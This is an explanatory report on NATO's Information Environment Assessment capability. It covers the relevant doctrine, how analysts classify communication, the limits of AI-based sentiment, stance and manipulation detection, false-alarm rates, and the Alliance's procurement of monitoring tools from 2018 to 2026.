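# NATO's Information Environment Assessment Capability and Its Use of AI

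## What information environment assessment is and whom it serves

Information environment assessment (IEA) is NATO's monitoring and analysis of public communication about the Alliance. Staff follow news outlets, social media and other sources to find out who is talking about NATO, which of them are part of hostile campaigns, and whether NATO's messages have any effect. They report their findings to the Alliance's civilian and military leaders and to the officials who plan its public communication. NATO (2025) describes the capability as a combination of skilled people, repeatable processes and technology. The technology includes artificial intelligence, which helps analysts collect and sort more material than they could read.

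NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (AJP-10.1, 2023) defines the "information environment" as information itself, the people, organisations and systems that receive, process and convey it, and the physical, virtual and cognitive space in which they do so. This includes radio masts, WhatsApp channels, markets where people exchange news, and the beliefs they form there. The doctrine treats what happens in people's minds as decisive because it drives behaviour, but also as unobservable, so analysts have to infer it from what people say and do.

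IEA serves strategic communications (StratCom), the function that uses words, images and actions to inform and influence audiences. Actions matter as much as statements, because moving a battalion sends a message even without a press release. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Strategic Communications* (2023), or AJP-10, gives StratCom the task of understanding and shaping the information environment in support of the Alliance's aims.

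### Who designs it, who buys it, who uses it

NATO has two strategic commands. Allied Command Operations runs military operations, and Allied Command Transformation (ACT), in Norfolk, Virginia, develops future capabilities. According to ACT's fact sheet *Information Environment Assessment (IEA)* (2019), NATO's International Military Staff told both commands to develop and implement an IEA capability. ACT took on the design and experiments. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which procures and runs much of the Alliance's information technology, buys the technology.

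The users work at NATO headquarters in Brussels and in the operational commands. The headquarters has an IEA Unit among its communications staff. At SHAPE, the headquarters of Allied Command Operations, NATO advertised a post in 2026 for someone to track narratives and hostile activity with commercial monitoring tools and to give early warning. Joint Force Command Norfolk has an IEA Branch, for which NATO sought a specialist in audience research. NATO's *Staff Assistant (IEA Monitor)* advertised a monitoring post at Allied Maritime Command in Northwood, near London, in 2025. These job advertisements show how NATO has arranged the work on paper but are poor evidence of how well staff do it. The regional commands also have different interests. In *Merlin, NATO's new information tool*, the defence news site B2 expected the command in Naples to watch the Middle East and the Mediterranean, and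 the one in Brunssum, in the Netherlands, to watch the north.

### The problem it was meant to solve

Blunt, Riley and three colleagues, all from ACT, NATO headquarters or NCIA, wrote *Using Data Analytics and Machine Learning to Assess NATO's Information Environment* (2018) about a system they were helping to build. They reported that StratCom staff at the time assessed the information environment by "predominantly manual methods". These methods drew on expert knowledge, but there was too much public data (volume), in too many languages and from too many kinds of source (variety). Messages and trends could also change fast (velocity), and much of the material might be misleading (veracity).

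These four properties are the standard description of a "big data" problem, and the paper proposed data analytics and machine learning to address it. It cautioned that models would need large quantities of data, time from data scientists, and subject experts to explain what the data meant. The paper gives no count of what the manual analysts had missed, so its case rests on scale alone. That is a plausible basis, but it leaves no baseline for judging the software.

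ACT staff told B2 that posts and websites had been justifying a Russian presence in Crimea for weeks before Russia seized the peninsula in 2014, going back to the start of the Maidan protests in Kyiv. NATO had no tool for detecting this and was taken by surprise. The example explains why the programme appeals to a military alliance, but it is a judgement made in hindsight. A monitoring tool might not have picked out these signs from everything else people were posting that winter.

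In its 2019 fact sheet, NATO Allied Command Transformation said IEA was for identifying misinformation and hostile narratives, spotting early signs of "hybrid" action (which mixes military and non-military, open and covert means), and assessing the effect of NATO's own communication. Its 2023 article *Information Environment Assessment Capability Programme Plan Initiated* added the aim of understanding audiences more deeply by identifying social groups and their behaviour. The article also tied IEA to communication meant to "confuse, coerce, distract or deceive", which is relevant to a dispute about influence.

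These jobs have conflicting requirements. Early warning has to be quick and will produce false alarms. Measuring whether a campaign changed anyone's mind requires a baseline and time, because behaviour does not usually change at once, as NATO acknowledges in AJP-10.1.

### Why NATO calls it the "understand" function

During the COVID-19 pandemic, NATO described its work against disinformation as a model with two tracks, "Understand" and "Engage", in a text that the fact-checking site StopFake republished. Analysts tracked information relevant to NATO's mission and evaluated its communications under "Understand", and communicators used those findings under "Engage" to decide what to say and to whom. In 2023 ACT used the same label, writing that IEA delivers the "understand" function for StratCom. This function covers NATO's own, earned and hostile communications, meaning what the Alliance,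 third parties and adversaries say.

The insistence on people and process also has a practical reason. NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) noted that very few member nations have military data scientists or analysts who specialise in publicly available information, so NATO would have to recruit civilians. ACT put the need at 48 new civilian posts and 18 reclassified military ones across the command structure and headquarters. The initial capability that NATO declared in 2019 relied on in-house methods and a "minimal core workforce".

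### Its place in military doctrine

AJP-10, NATO's main doctrine for StratCom, places IEA under the heading "Understanding", ahead of planning and execution. AJP-10.1 gives the details and makes the information operations staff responsible for IEA. These officers analyse, plan, integrate and assess activities meant to affect what audiences think and do, and a dedicated team among them carries out IEA.

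In this doctrine, IEA covers much more than media monitoring. The team begins with a baseline study of a region's history, culture and geography. It then examines politics, the military, the economy, society, infrastructure and information, and works out how people there get their news. After analysing communications, the team sorts audiences into the public, stakeholders and actors, according to how far each can affect NATO's objectives, and places them on a scale from friendly to hostile. Finally, it recommends to the commander which audiences to influence and how.

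AJP-10.1 illustrates this with an invented country, Blueland, where an armed group recruits children under 16. Mothers have great influence. They tolerate the group because it is one of the few sources of income, but they fear for their children. The analysts suggest building trust with the mothers, stressing the dangers of fighting and supporting local employment. They would judge progress by whether jobs increase and more men of fighting age take them. Target audience analysis, a closer study of what might change the audience's behaviour, begins only after the commander approves the audience.

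Commanders also use IEA day to day. NATO expects information operations staff to brief them on changes in audience behaviour and on predictions for the next 48 hours. In wargames, the staff are expected to forecast how audiences will react to each plan. They may also use IEA to identify targets whose physical destruction would impair an adversary's ability to make decisions. These proposed targets go through the ordinary targeting process for approval.

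IEA is closely related to intelligence work. It most resembles the joint intelligence preparation of the operating environment, in which staff describe the area of operations, evaluate the actors in it and work out what those actors are likely to do. That process focuses heavily on terrain, weather and the enemy's tactics, while IEA starts from what audiences hear, what they believe and how they might behave. Commanders receive both, combined with their own analysis of the mission, as a "comprehensive understanding of the operating environment". IEA also adds findings about the information environment to the intelligence picture, and the IEA team depends on intelligence collection to monitor audiences.

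Open-source intelligence is harder to tell apart from IEA, because both use public material. They differ mostly in customer and purpose. NATO has a separate doctrine for open-source intelligence, numbered within its intelligence series. At headquarters, the Joint Intelligence and Security Division's role is to give decision-makers strategic intelligence, according to NATO's 2026 vacancy notice *Senior Analyst, Middle East*, whereas IEA staff answer to communicators. The tools still overlap. Blunt and colleagues planned to build the first IEA capability on the Alliance Open Source System, a service developed for intelligence analysts that drew 90% of its content from subscriptions. ACT has acknowledged that several NATO programmes examine the same environment and has said it wants to find efficiencies among them.

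At headquarters the two kinds of analyst have worked together. In the French Ministry of Armed Forces' interview *The fight against information threats at NATO*, Marie-Doha Besancenot, then Assistant Secretary General for Public Diplomacy, described a task force of about ten people. Communications analysts brought the topics that were spreading online. Intelligence colleagues and staff from NATO's crisis centre helped establish whether anything was happening at the same time in the physical world or in cyberspace, or whether the excitement was confined to Twitter.

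### The approach of October 2024

On 18 October 2024 Allied defence ministers endorsed a common policy on what NATO now calls information threats. NATO (2024) defines these as intentional, harmful, manipulative and coordinated activities, by states or others, that have or could have a negative impact on NATO and Allies. The policy builds on IEA and commits NATO to using AI for the assessment and to studying how hostile actors use AI. NATO also says it is investing in a system to process large volumes of publicly and commercially available data, linked to the teams that deal with other hybrid threats.

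In 2019 ACT expected IEA to help identify misinformation, but NATO's definition of information threats now excludes misinformation because people spread it without malicious intent. Showing that a claim is false is therefore not enough to call it an information threat. Analysts must also judge intent and coordination, for which NATO uses a scheme called the ABCDE model.

NATO sorts its responses into four functions: understand, prevent, contain and mitigate, and recover. It publicly mentions IEA only under "understand", where analysts monitor sources and produce threat assessments. IEA's role in the other three can be inferred from what each requires.

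Prevention depends on early warning. If analysts see a hostile narrative forming, NATO can "pre-bunk" it by publishing accurate information first, much as it announces military exercises well in advance. A new NATO Rapid Response Group passes warnings between Allies. Headquarters staff and national experts take part in the group voluntarily.

Containing and mitigating an incident starts with deciding whether to respond at all, since a rebuttal can carry a marginal story to a wider public. Besancenot explained that, for her staff, a narrative that stayed in conspiracy circles did not necessarily need an answer, but NATO might speak out if it moved into groups that were usually moderate and able to sway public opinion. To apply that rule, analysts have to map who is repeating a story. The available responses include corrections, public attribution and what NATO (2024), in a fact sheet, calls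 "countering hostile narratives". The last of these fits poorly with NATO's claim, in the same fact sheet, that it focuses on manipulative behaviour instead of content.

To recover from an incident, NATO and its members review an adversary's tactics and the weaknesses it exploited, then adjust their responses. IEA can supply the record of the incident. It is also supposed to show whether NATO's response worked, which is harder. Besancenot cited Bulgaria, where polls had shown opinion of the Alliance worsening. NATO responded with a documentary about the country's accession, choosing television to reach older people. Besancenot gave no figures on whether opinion recovered.

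### Changes at headquarters in 2025 and 2026

NATO does not appear to have revised the policy since ministers endorsed it, but the offices that carry it out have changed considerably. The IEA Unit was still part of the Public Diplomacy Division in NATO's *Data Analyst*, a 2025 vacancy notice, which placed it in a section called Data Insights and Information Threats. Secretary General Mark Rutte then cut the number of headquarters divisions from eight to six. Public Diplomacy was one of the two to be cut, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, which was recounting a report by Politico. NATO's *International Staff officials* (2026) listed no public diplomacy division by March 2026.

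The IEA Unit still exists and now sits with the audience researchers in the Policy, Plans and Assessment Section of a new Office of Strategic Communications, according to *Policy and Plans Officer*, a NATO vacancy notice with a June 2026 deadline. Allison Hart, NATO's spokesperson since July 2025, directs the office.

Other work against information threats fared worse. LRT, Lithuania's public broadcaster, reported in *NATO reform* that the Public Diplomacy Division had disbanded the team that published in Russian on social media to counter Russian propaganda. Gerlinde Niehus, a former NATO official, thought the aim was to please President Trump, while Lithuania's ambassador to NATO, Darius Jauniškis, thought NATO genuinely wanted to be more efficient. LRT also reported that NATO would stop funding external projects. The 2024 approach had included grants to civil society as one way to counter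 information threats.

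## How public communication is classified and analysed

IEA analysts sort communication about NATO into three categories. ACT defined them in a set of answers to companies that might supply the software, Allied Command Transformation's *Information Environment Assessment Capability (IEAC)* (2022):

- **Own communications** are what NATO and "relevant Allied officials" develop and publish through official channels.
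- **Earned communications** are anything third parties say about a topic or organisation, over a given period, that NATO did not generate and does not control. They can be positive, neutral or negative.
- **Hostile communications** are actors and activities that analysts assess to be "deliberately and purposefully hostile to NATO and Allies".

The categories overlap, because hostile communications directed at NATO are technically a subset of earned ones. ACT uses earned communications to gauge effect, since a change in what third parties say may show that someone's message is working. But a count that includes Russian state media will make public opinion look less favourable to NATO than a count that excludes them.

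A company asked whether the software should label communication as hostile or earned. Allied Command Transformation (ACT) left that open but gave two examples: criticism of NATO by President Macron would be own communication, and praise of NATO by Russia would still be hostile. Both examples classify communication by its sender alone, whereas the written definition of "hostile" requires a judgement about purpose, and praise is not obviously hostile. ACT described the scheme as "sender/org agnostic" rather than content agnostic, which seems backwards.

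There are good reasons to classify communication by its sender. Software can apply the rule from a list of accounts, two analysts will usually reach the same answer, and NATO staff don't have to label a French president's statements "hostile". But the rule only works when analysts know who the sender is.

### Hard cases and the ABCDE model

A different test uses the four elements of an information threat in NATO's 2024 policy: intent, harm, manipulation and coordination. The table applies both approaches to some difficult cases.

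| Case | Written definition (2022) | Sender rule in ACT's examples | Information threat (2024)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The French president criticises NATO | Own | Own | No |
| The Russian government praises NATO | Unclear | Hostile | Only as part of a harmful, manipulative campaign |
| A citizen sincerely repeats a Kremlin claim | Earned | Earned | No, though the campaign behind the claim may be |
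| An independent journalist criticises NATO | Earned, unless an analyst reads the criticism as deliberate hostility | Earned | No, without manipulation and coordination |
| An undisclosed proxy poses as a local news site | Hostile, if analysts discover its purpose | Earned, until they identify the sponsor | Yes, if analysts can show the four elements |

The policy is clearest in the citizen's case. The citizen means no harm, so the post is not a threat, but it is still evidence of how far the claim has spread.

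The definition also helps the journalist, but less securely. A columnist who wants NATO dissolved acts intentionally and may harm its reputation, and a peace group that organises a petition is also coordinated. The definition excludes them only because it requires the activity to be "manipulative". NATO's examples of manipulation include fake accounts and "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", meaning accounts that work together while hiding the fact. NATO says it moved away from the word "disinformation" because people had come to use it as a label for opinions they disagreed with.

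NATO's definition of foreign interference expressly covers proxies inside and outside a state's own territory, which settles how to classify a proxy but not how to find one.

The ABCDE model is meant to help with this. Analysts examine the actor (who is behind the activity), the behaviour (how they operate), the content (what they say), the degree (how far it spreads) and the effect (what it changes). The sender rule is based only on the actor. The model lets analysts start from behaviour, such as a batch of accounts with stolen profile photos, before they know who is paying. The NATO fact sheet lists the five elements without thresholds or weights, so two analysts could still reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

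### From data to decision

Allied Command Transformation's *Request for Information RFI-ACT-SACT-21-129* uses the name "Data to Decision" for the full process, from data sources through data management and analysis to report writing. In a later scope of work, NATO (2024) listed the functions a supplier should provide, including filtering, topic clustering, sentiment analysis, network analysis and the detection of manipulation. Both documents describe what NATO wanted and do not show how well any of it works.

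Suppose NATO holds a naval exercise in the Baltic, and a rumour spreads that the ships have ruined the fishing grounds. (The example is invented.)

Analysts choose keywords and sources within limits on what NATO may collect. In 2022 Allied Command Transformation said Twitter alone was not enough, and noted that Facebook was in decline while Twitch and TikTok were growing. The typical mistake is to treat the people who are easy to monitor as representative of the public. For example, if Baltic fishermen spread a rumour in closed chat groups, it may look smaller than it is.

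**Collection.** At that time staff collected data with a version of Brandwatch, a commercial monitoring tool, and assessed it manually. They usually tracked topics by the day. Under the 2024 scope of work, data would come from contracted vendors, with scraping (copying pages automatically) as a fallback. Collection can miss some kinds of sites more than others. When Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) built *SWARM*, a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda in search results, they could not use 517 of the 2,700 results they sampled. Russian state-linked sites were over-represented among the initial failures, and a second attempt recovered most of them.

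ACT wanted translation into English and French that was at least as accurate as Google Translate and could pick up diplomatic nuance. Translation may now be a minor problem for web pages. When Tonneau and colleagues gave models the original text instead of an English translation, scores changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Slang is riskier to translate. In a 2026 competition on Arabic tweets, one team found that translating training examples out of Arabic and back corrupted dialect idioms and made its system worse.

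**Filtering.** Software discards posts unrelated to the topic, such as advertisements. Mistakes at this stage affect every later one. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of politicians' posts and language models' political stances, used a small model to pick out controversial posts. In a check on 200 posts, 86% of those it picked were controversial (its precision), but it found only 65% of the controversial ones (its recall). Some later errors in classifying stance seemed to come from posts the filter should have removed.

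**Topic clustering.** *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Bertolin and colleagues, 2024), published by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which does not speak for NATO, describes the usual method. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm then merges neighbouring texts into clusters. Analysts see the clusters above a certain size as possible emerging narratives, and a language model can summarise each one. A new rumour may stay hidden while its cluster is below that size, which is when a warning would be most useful. Posts that spread the fishing rumour and posts that debunk it may also land in one cluster, because they discuss the same thing.

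### Sentiment is not stance

Sentiment analysis estimates the emotional tone of a text, while stance detection estimates whether the writer is for or against a particular target. A simple sentiment tool will probably score the sentence "the exercise is a disaster for Moscow" as negative because of the word "disaster". But the writer thinks the exercise hurts Russia and may well approve of it. A dashboard that adds up sentiment about the exercise would then count a supporter as a critic. The stance also depends on who is writing, since a worried Russian nationalist could post the same words.

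Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues analysed posts from the first four weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Negative posts were the most common kind under #ukraine, #russia and #nato alike, so sentiment alone gave little indication of whom people blamed. They recommended "directional" sentiment, which scores the attitude towards each named person or organisation separately and so is close to stance.

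The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to score the same Latvian news article 100 times each. Both models gave varying answers, but GPT-3.5 was much less consistent and produced scores for NATO and Ukraine where GPT-4 gave none. They concluded that analysts could not yet fully rely on generative AI. Both models are now several generations old, and the test measured consistency on only one article.

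Recent systems do better, but the scores depend heavily on what the test counts. Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026) ran the competition on Arabic tweets mentioned above and reported the results in *StanceEval 2026*. Teams had to label tweets as for, against or neither on subjects absent from the training data. The competition used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best system scored 0.90 on 352 tweets about women driving, and another scored 0.94 on 644 tweets about electric cars and a three-term school year. Most of the top systems combined several language models or gave them similar labelled examples.

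Those headline scores average only the "for" and "against" categories. With "neither" included, the winning scores fell to 0.66 and 0.88. The most common error was assigning a stance to neutral posts, such as headlines and factual reports. The lower figures matter more for NATO, since much of what people publish about a naval exercise will be plain news. Users also often expressed strong opposition through sarcastic congratulations, which systems that relied on positive words classified as support.

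Tonneau and colleagues tested models on a task closer to IEA's work on hostile narratives. Human coders judged whether 2,183 search results supported one of twenty pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions mainly hurt Europe. The pages were in Arabic, English, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian, and 18% of them supported the narrative in question. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached an F1 of 0.73 on the original text and 0.71 on English translations. Smaller models often mistook discussion of a narrative for endorsement. People made the same mistake. When two coders disagreed, a third decided in 62% of cases that the page did not support the narrative. Agreement among coders was only moderate, so some of the models' apparent errors are differences of opinion.

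The same experiment also tested classification by sender. A blocklist of known Russian propaganda sites found only 35% of the supporting pages, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative. Most of the pages it missed were on ordinary sites, including mainstream news. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions were a "boomerang" for Europe. Classifying by content catches such a page, but disliking sanctions does not make a German columnist part of a Russian campaign. NATO's focus on behaviour is supposed to leave this kind of opinion alone.

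Language models may also have their own biases. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far three models agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements under 112 language conditions. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100, the average score was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. The experiment did not test the models' accuracy as classifiers, but the results are a reason to check that any model used to score stance gives the same text similar scores in different languages.

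### Finding networks and manipulation

Network analysis represents accounts as points and their reposts or replies as lines between them. Algorithms then find communities of closely linked accounts and the accounts whose posts others repeat most. For the fishing rumour, this could show whether it has moved from conspiracy channels to fishing forums. But people who agree also behave alike, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cautions that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation. Fishermen's associations sharing a petition on the same morning could look much like a network of fake accounts.

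Software for detecting manipulation looks for more specific traces, such as identical text, shared links or posts published within minutes of each other. It is hard to test because researchers rarely know which real accounts belong to a campaign. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) avoided this problem by inserting invented campaigns, written by a language model, into real English and Russian messages from up to 195 Telegram channels. It scored how well each detector ranked campaign channels above ordinary ones, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than chance.

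The older methods were easy to evade. A detector of identical text found copy-and-paste campaigns perfectly, but its score fell to 0.36–0.53 once each channel paraphrased the message. A detector of simultaneous posting scored at least 0.95, but fell to about chance when the channels spread their posts over six hours. An operator with a language model can do both with almost no effort.

Comparing meanings worked much better. With embeddings that cover both Russian and English, the detector found every campaign in which each channel posted the message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in one language and half in the other. When each channel posted a vague claim only once a day, the ranking score was still high, at 0.87 to 0.94, but at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

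The detector's error rate also varied between groups. When set to catch 80% of the channels in the hardest quiet campaign, it wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of channels aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Channels that repeat the same sources as their neighbours were the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

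Detectors can also mistake sincere citizens for members of a campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where some ordinary channels picked up the campaign's story and restated it. The detector then flagged several of these channels as members. All the detectors performed badly in the simulation, so the numbers are weak evidence, but similar content alone cannot distinguish a campaign from the people it has persuaded. To tell them apart, analysts need to know how old the accounts are and who influenced whom.

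### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose 5,000 of 1,000,000 posts about an exercise belong to a hostile campaign, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 4,500 posts and wrongly flag 49,750.

| | Campaign posts | Other posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 49,750 | 54,250 |
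| Not flagged | 500 | 945,250 | 945,750 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 54,250 flags, or about 8%, are correct. For half of them to be correct at the same catch rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%.

A flagged post needs review before it can be counted as hostile. If NATO reported the number of flags as the size of the campaign, it would overstate the campaign's size nearly elevenfold, and most of the people it counted as hostile would be ordinary users. Human review is necessary, but reading every flagged post would take about 900 hours at one minute each. Reviewers would also get used to answering "no", which would make real cases easier to miss.

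Analysts can reduce their workload by reviewing accounts or clusters instead of single posts, starting with the most suspicious. They can also require a second signal. If another detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 62% of the flags they agreed on would be correct. Full independence is unlikely, though. For example, two models that both misclassify discussion of a rumour as endorsement will wrongly flag the same posts. Staff should also read a random sample of unflagged posts, because otherwise they will not find out about the 500 the detector missed.

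### The analyst's judgement and the report

Analysts see the results on a dashboard. NATO's 2024 scope of work asked for interactive dashboards with "indicators and warnings", and Brandwatch (2026) said that the system NATO selected would include sentiment analysis and trend detection. None of the accuracy studies above tested that system. A dashboard can mislead even when each model behind it works well. For example, a jump in posts about fishing may only mean that someone added a keyword or data source. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore wanted analysts to be able to see how the software produced each graph.

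Allied Command Transformation expected the software to help analysts draw conclusions and make recommendations, so people would still decide what to conclude. For the fishing rumour, an analyst would read the posts, trace where the story started and check whether anyone had found dead fish. Under the 2024 policy, staff should also look beyond online content and assess information operations that accompany cyber activity, staged protests or sabotage (NATO, 2024).

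The report then goes to NATO's leaders and communicators. Besancenot told the French Ministry of Armed Forces that her task force's role was to raise alerts in real time, so analysts may have little time for checking. If an analyst finds that forty new accounts with false identities started the rumour on the same night, they can report a probable information threat and state how confident they are. A rumour that started with a fishing cooperative that had caught no fish would instead be classified as earned communications, and NATO's communicators would need to respond to a real complaint.

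## What was tested, built and bought from 2018 to 2026

ACT ran a series of IEA experiments before NATO declared the capability ready for first use. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Fact Sheet* (2019) lists four reports on them:

- Global4Sight "Field" Experiment (February 2018)
- Assessment of Adversarial Communications Experiment (March 2018)
- Assessment of NATO-own Communication Experiment (August 2018)
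- IEA Validation Experiment at exercise Trident Juncture (January 2019)

Only the titles and dates of Global4Sight and the two assessments are public. ACT has not said who took part, what data they used or what they found. The assessments match the "hostile" and "own" categories, so ACT may have tried the two categories separately before combining them at Trident Juncture. ACT wrote that the results were "shaping" its work for 2019, which does not indicate whether they were good or bad.

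### The fusion cell in Oslo

More is known about Trident Juncture, a 2018 exercise in and around Norway that involved all 29 of the then Allies. NATO (2018) described the IEA experiment in an article published during the exercise. The military scenario was fictional, but the analysts worked with real public communication about the exercise as it appeared.

Joint Force Command Naples set up an Information Fusion Cell in Oslo for the live part of the exercise, from 25 October to 7 November. Its staff came from NATO headquarters, the commands in Naples and Brunssum, ACT, Norway, other contributing nations and private companies. Analysts in different places used various tools to monitor own, hostile and earned communications about the exercise. Strategic analysts then reconciled the findings, compared them with NATO's communication objectives and wrote a report for the cell's director and higher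 commands.

The experiment was therefore mainly a test of how people should work together. ACT wanted to validate a concept that set out a method, assigned responsibilities and encouraged the use of data analytics. NATO did not say what would have counted as failure. It also did not describe a comparison team doing ordinary media monitoring, so it is hard to tell whether the cell noticed more than NATO's communicators would have anyway.

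A planned exercise is also an easy test of early warning. The analysts knew the dates, place and topic in advance, whereas in early 2014 NATO did not know to look at Crimea. ACT's final report may cover these points, but ACT does not appear to have published it.

### An initial capability without new technology

NATO declared an initial operating capability in June 2019. Allied Command Transformation (ACT) had planned a nearly year-long experiment on IEA technology for 2019, but its *2020 Fact Sheet* (2020) listed the experiment for 2020. NATO thus declared the capability before ACT had carried out its main technology experiment. No results from that experiment are public.

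In January 2022 Allied Command Transformation (ACT) told potential suppliers that IEA had been declared initially operational only "to a certain part". Staff were producing reports by set procedures but still relied on Brandwatch and manual assessment. They did not analyse images or live video, though ACT was interested in both.

This was a working service, and the 2019 declaration is defensible if it meant that a small team had a method and customers for its reports. The declaration does not mention AI, and ACT was still hoping to obtain the machine learning and predictive analytics it described to the same suppliers.

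ACT had expected to reach the final milestone, full operating capability, in 2022. Instead, it began that year by asking companies what they could offer. It wanted a modular system on NATO's unclassified network that could serve at least 25 users and grow without slowing down. It planned to submit a programme plan in June 2022 and thought a request for proposals might follow within one or two years. ACT attributed this timetable to the rules for projects the Allies fund jointly. Under these rules, NATO's governing committees must approve a plan before the organisation that will carry it out prepares detailed proposals.

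### Merlin

Meanwhile, ACT was paying for a prototype data analytics engine called Merlin. In its 2022 answers to suppliers, ACT named the builders only as "GMU & SNL". SNL is almost certainly Sandia National Laboratories, a contractor-run US government research centre, because ACT mentions "Sandia Laboratories" in another answer about the prototype. B2 described ACT's partner as a US government agency specialising in data analysis, which roughly fits. GMU is probably George Mason University in Virginia, but ACT did not spell out the initials and B2 did not mention a university.

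B2's reporter saw Merlin on a visit to Norfolk. Staff chose the countries, regions and subjects to follow, and Merlin searched news, blogs, Twitter, Instagram and other networks for particular items or words. It counted how often they appeared and showed how the count changed over hours or days and from place to place. Staff treated the same message repeated by several hundred Twitter accounts as a warning sign, though this check would miss paraphrased posts.

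B2 reported that Merlin's first results were already good, but its article gives no results, such as a campaign that Merlin found early, a count of false alarms or a comparison with Brandwatch, which NATO already had. B2 also noted that the tool was not yet fully implemented. One designer said the main challenge was to keep adapting it to a changing information environment and to be sure it captured everything needed.

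NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) wanted the Merlin prototype to inform the design of the later system, prove the concept and reduce the risk of adding new technology. A prototype can meet these aims without anyone using it for daily work. In 2022 ACT said IEA staff would soon be able to test Merlin, but it does not appear to have published an evaluation.

ACT intended to build on the Merlin prototype in a project numbered 0, which would add data sources and commercial software to keep the initial capability running while NATO developed its replacement. It is unclear what became of the project. The public procurement notices of 2024 and 2026 do not mention Merlin.

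### The programme plan of 2023

The Secretary General named IEA a high-priority programme at the Madrid summit in 2022. In early 2023 the Military Committee, which gives NATO's political leaders military advice, and the board that oversees NATO's common funding endorsed ACT's programme plan. As of April 2023 the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, had not yet approved the plan.

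The 2023 plan consisted of seven "materiel" projects, for things NATO would build or buy, and one "non-materiel" project. The materiel projects covered access to data, the computing environment and the software that analysts would use, which NATO would develop in stages. In 2022 ACT was still considering whether to adopt a member country's system, buy one from industry or create its own, possibly from Merlin. The 2023 plan combined commercial products with systems developed for NATO, an approach ACT called "Create+Buy".

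The non-materiel project mainly involved filling 66 posts, 48 civilian and 18 military. ACT treated filling them as a condition of full operating capability, along with new policy, doctrine and training. NATO has not published how many it has filled, but its vacancy notices from 2025 and 2026 show that it was recruiting for some IEA jobs.

The Council presumably approved the plan before December 2024, when NCIA began inviting bids under it. NATO does not appear to have announced the approval date.

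### Three purchases

NCIA has published notices for three IEA contracts. *Notification of Intent to Invite Bids* (2024) covers the data service. NCIA announced the other two on 9 March 2026, in *Information Environment Assessment Capability (IEAC) Data Platform* (2026) and *Information Environment Assessment Capability (IEAC) Audience Research* (2026).

| Purchase | Main functions | NCIA's estimate | Planned award | Position in early December 2026 |
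|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data service | Obtain public and commercial data, analyse them and provide dashboards | €11.667 million | 29 November 2025 | Consortium selected, very probably for this contract |
| Data platform | Produce reports, label data, manage tasks and connect to commercial data services | €5 million | 30 November 2026 | No award announced |
| Audience research | Carry out quantitative and qualitative research and report on it | €3.5 million | 30 November 2026 | No award announced |

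The estimates add up to about €20.2 million. NCIA made them before it received any bids, and it describes the figures for the platform and the research as a "rough order of magnitude". The total leaves out the salaries of IEA staff and whatever NATO paid for Merlin. For scale, NCIA awarded contracts worth €1.27 billion across all its work in 2025.

The data service collects and analyses public communication. It runs in the supplier's cloud, and both StratCom staff and NATO's open-source researchers are to use it. NCIA planned a single fixed-price contract from early 2026 to the end of 2028, with an estimated value of about €3.9 million a year. It intended to choose the winner by weighting technical quality at 80% and price at 20%.

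NCIA also wanted a supplier that would "always remain at the forefront" of AI and analytics, a requirement that is hard to enforce. The public summary sets no minimum accuracy for analysing sentiment or detecting manipulation. NCIA said bidders would receive more detailed requirements, so the contract may set a minimum, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

Unlike monitoring, audience research lets researchers question people who never post, or who post only in closed groups like those of the Baltic fishermen in the earlier example. If researchers ask similar people the same questions before and after a campaign, they can also look for a change in attitudes. NCIA plans to select several companies and have them compete for individual studies, which may cover any member country. It will judge them by their experience, their networks of local partners and their ability to organise research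 from design to analysis.

### Brandwatch, Blackbird.AI and their partners

On 10 February 2026 Brandwatch and Blackbird.AI, which analyses how narratives spread, announced that NCIA had selected their consortium to deliver an "advanced" IEA capability. According to ADS Advance's *Brandwatch and Blackbird.AI to deliver advanced IEAC to NATO* (2026), the other members include Osavul, Converseon and Trajaan, which analyses search engine queries. Brandwatch and Trajaan both belong to the communications company Cision.

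The evidence strongly suggests that the companies won the data service, although their announcement gave no contract number or price to confirm it. NCIA was the buyer, and the consortium's work matches the service: it is to monitor and analyse public and commercially available data for NATO's IEA staff. The announcement came ten weeks after the planned award date. It cannot have been about the platform or the audience research, because NCIA did not publish those opportunities until the following month. The €11.667 million is NCIA's estimate and may differ from what NATO is paying.

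NATO also chose suppliers it already knew. IEA staff were using Brandwatch by January 2022, and Blackbird.AI's chief executive, Wasim Khaled, said his company had worked with NATO for several years. Familiar suppliers can make a system easier to introduce. But NATO has not published what its earlier version of Brandwatch could do, so it is harder to tell how much of the "advanced" capability is new.

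Chris Riley, a headquarters official who had co-written the 2018 paper with Blunt, said in the announcement that the product "significantly enhances our ability to deliver data-driven insights at scale", but gave no figures. Riley's office is one of the customers, so the statement is more informative than the suppliers' praise. But NCIA had expected the service to begin only in January, so there had been little time to measure an improvement.

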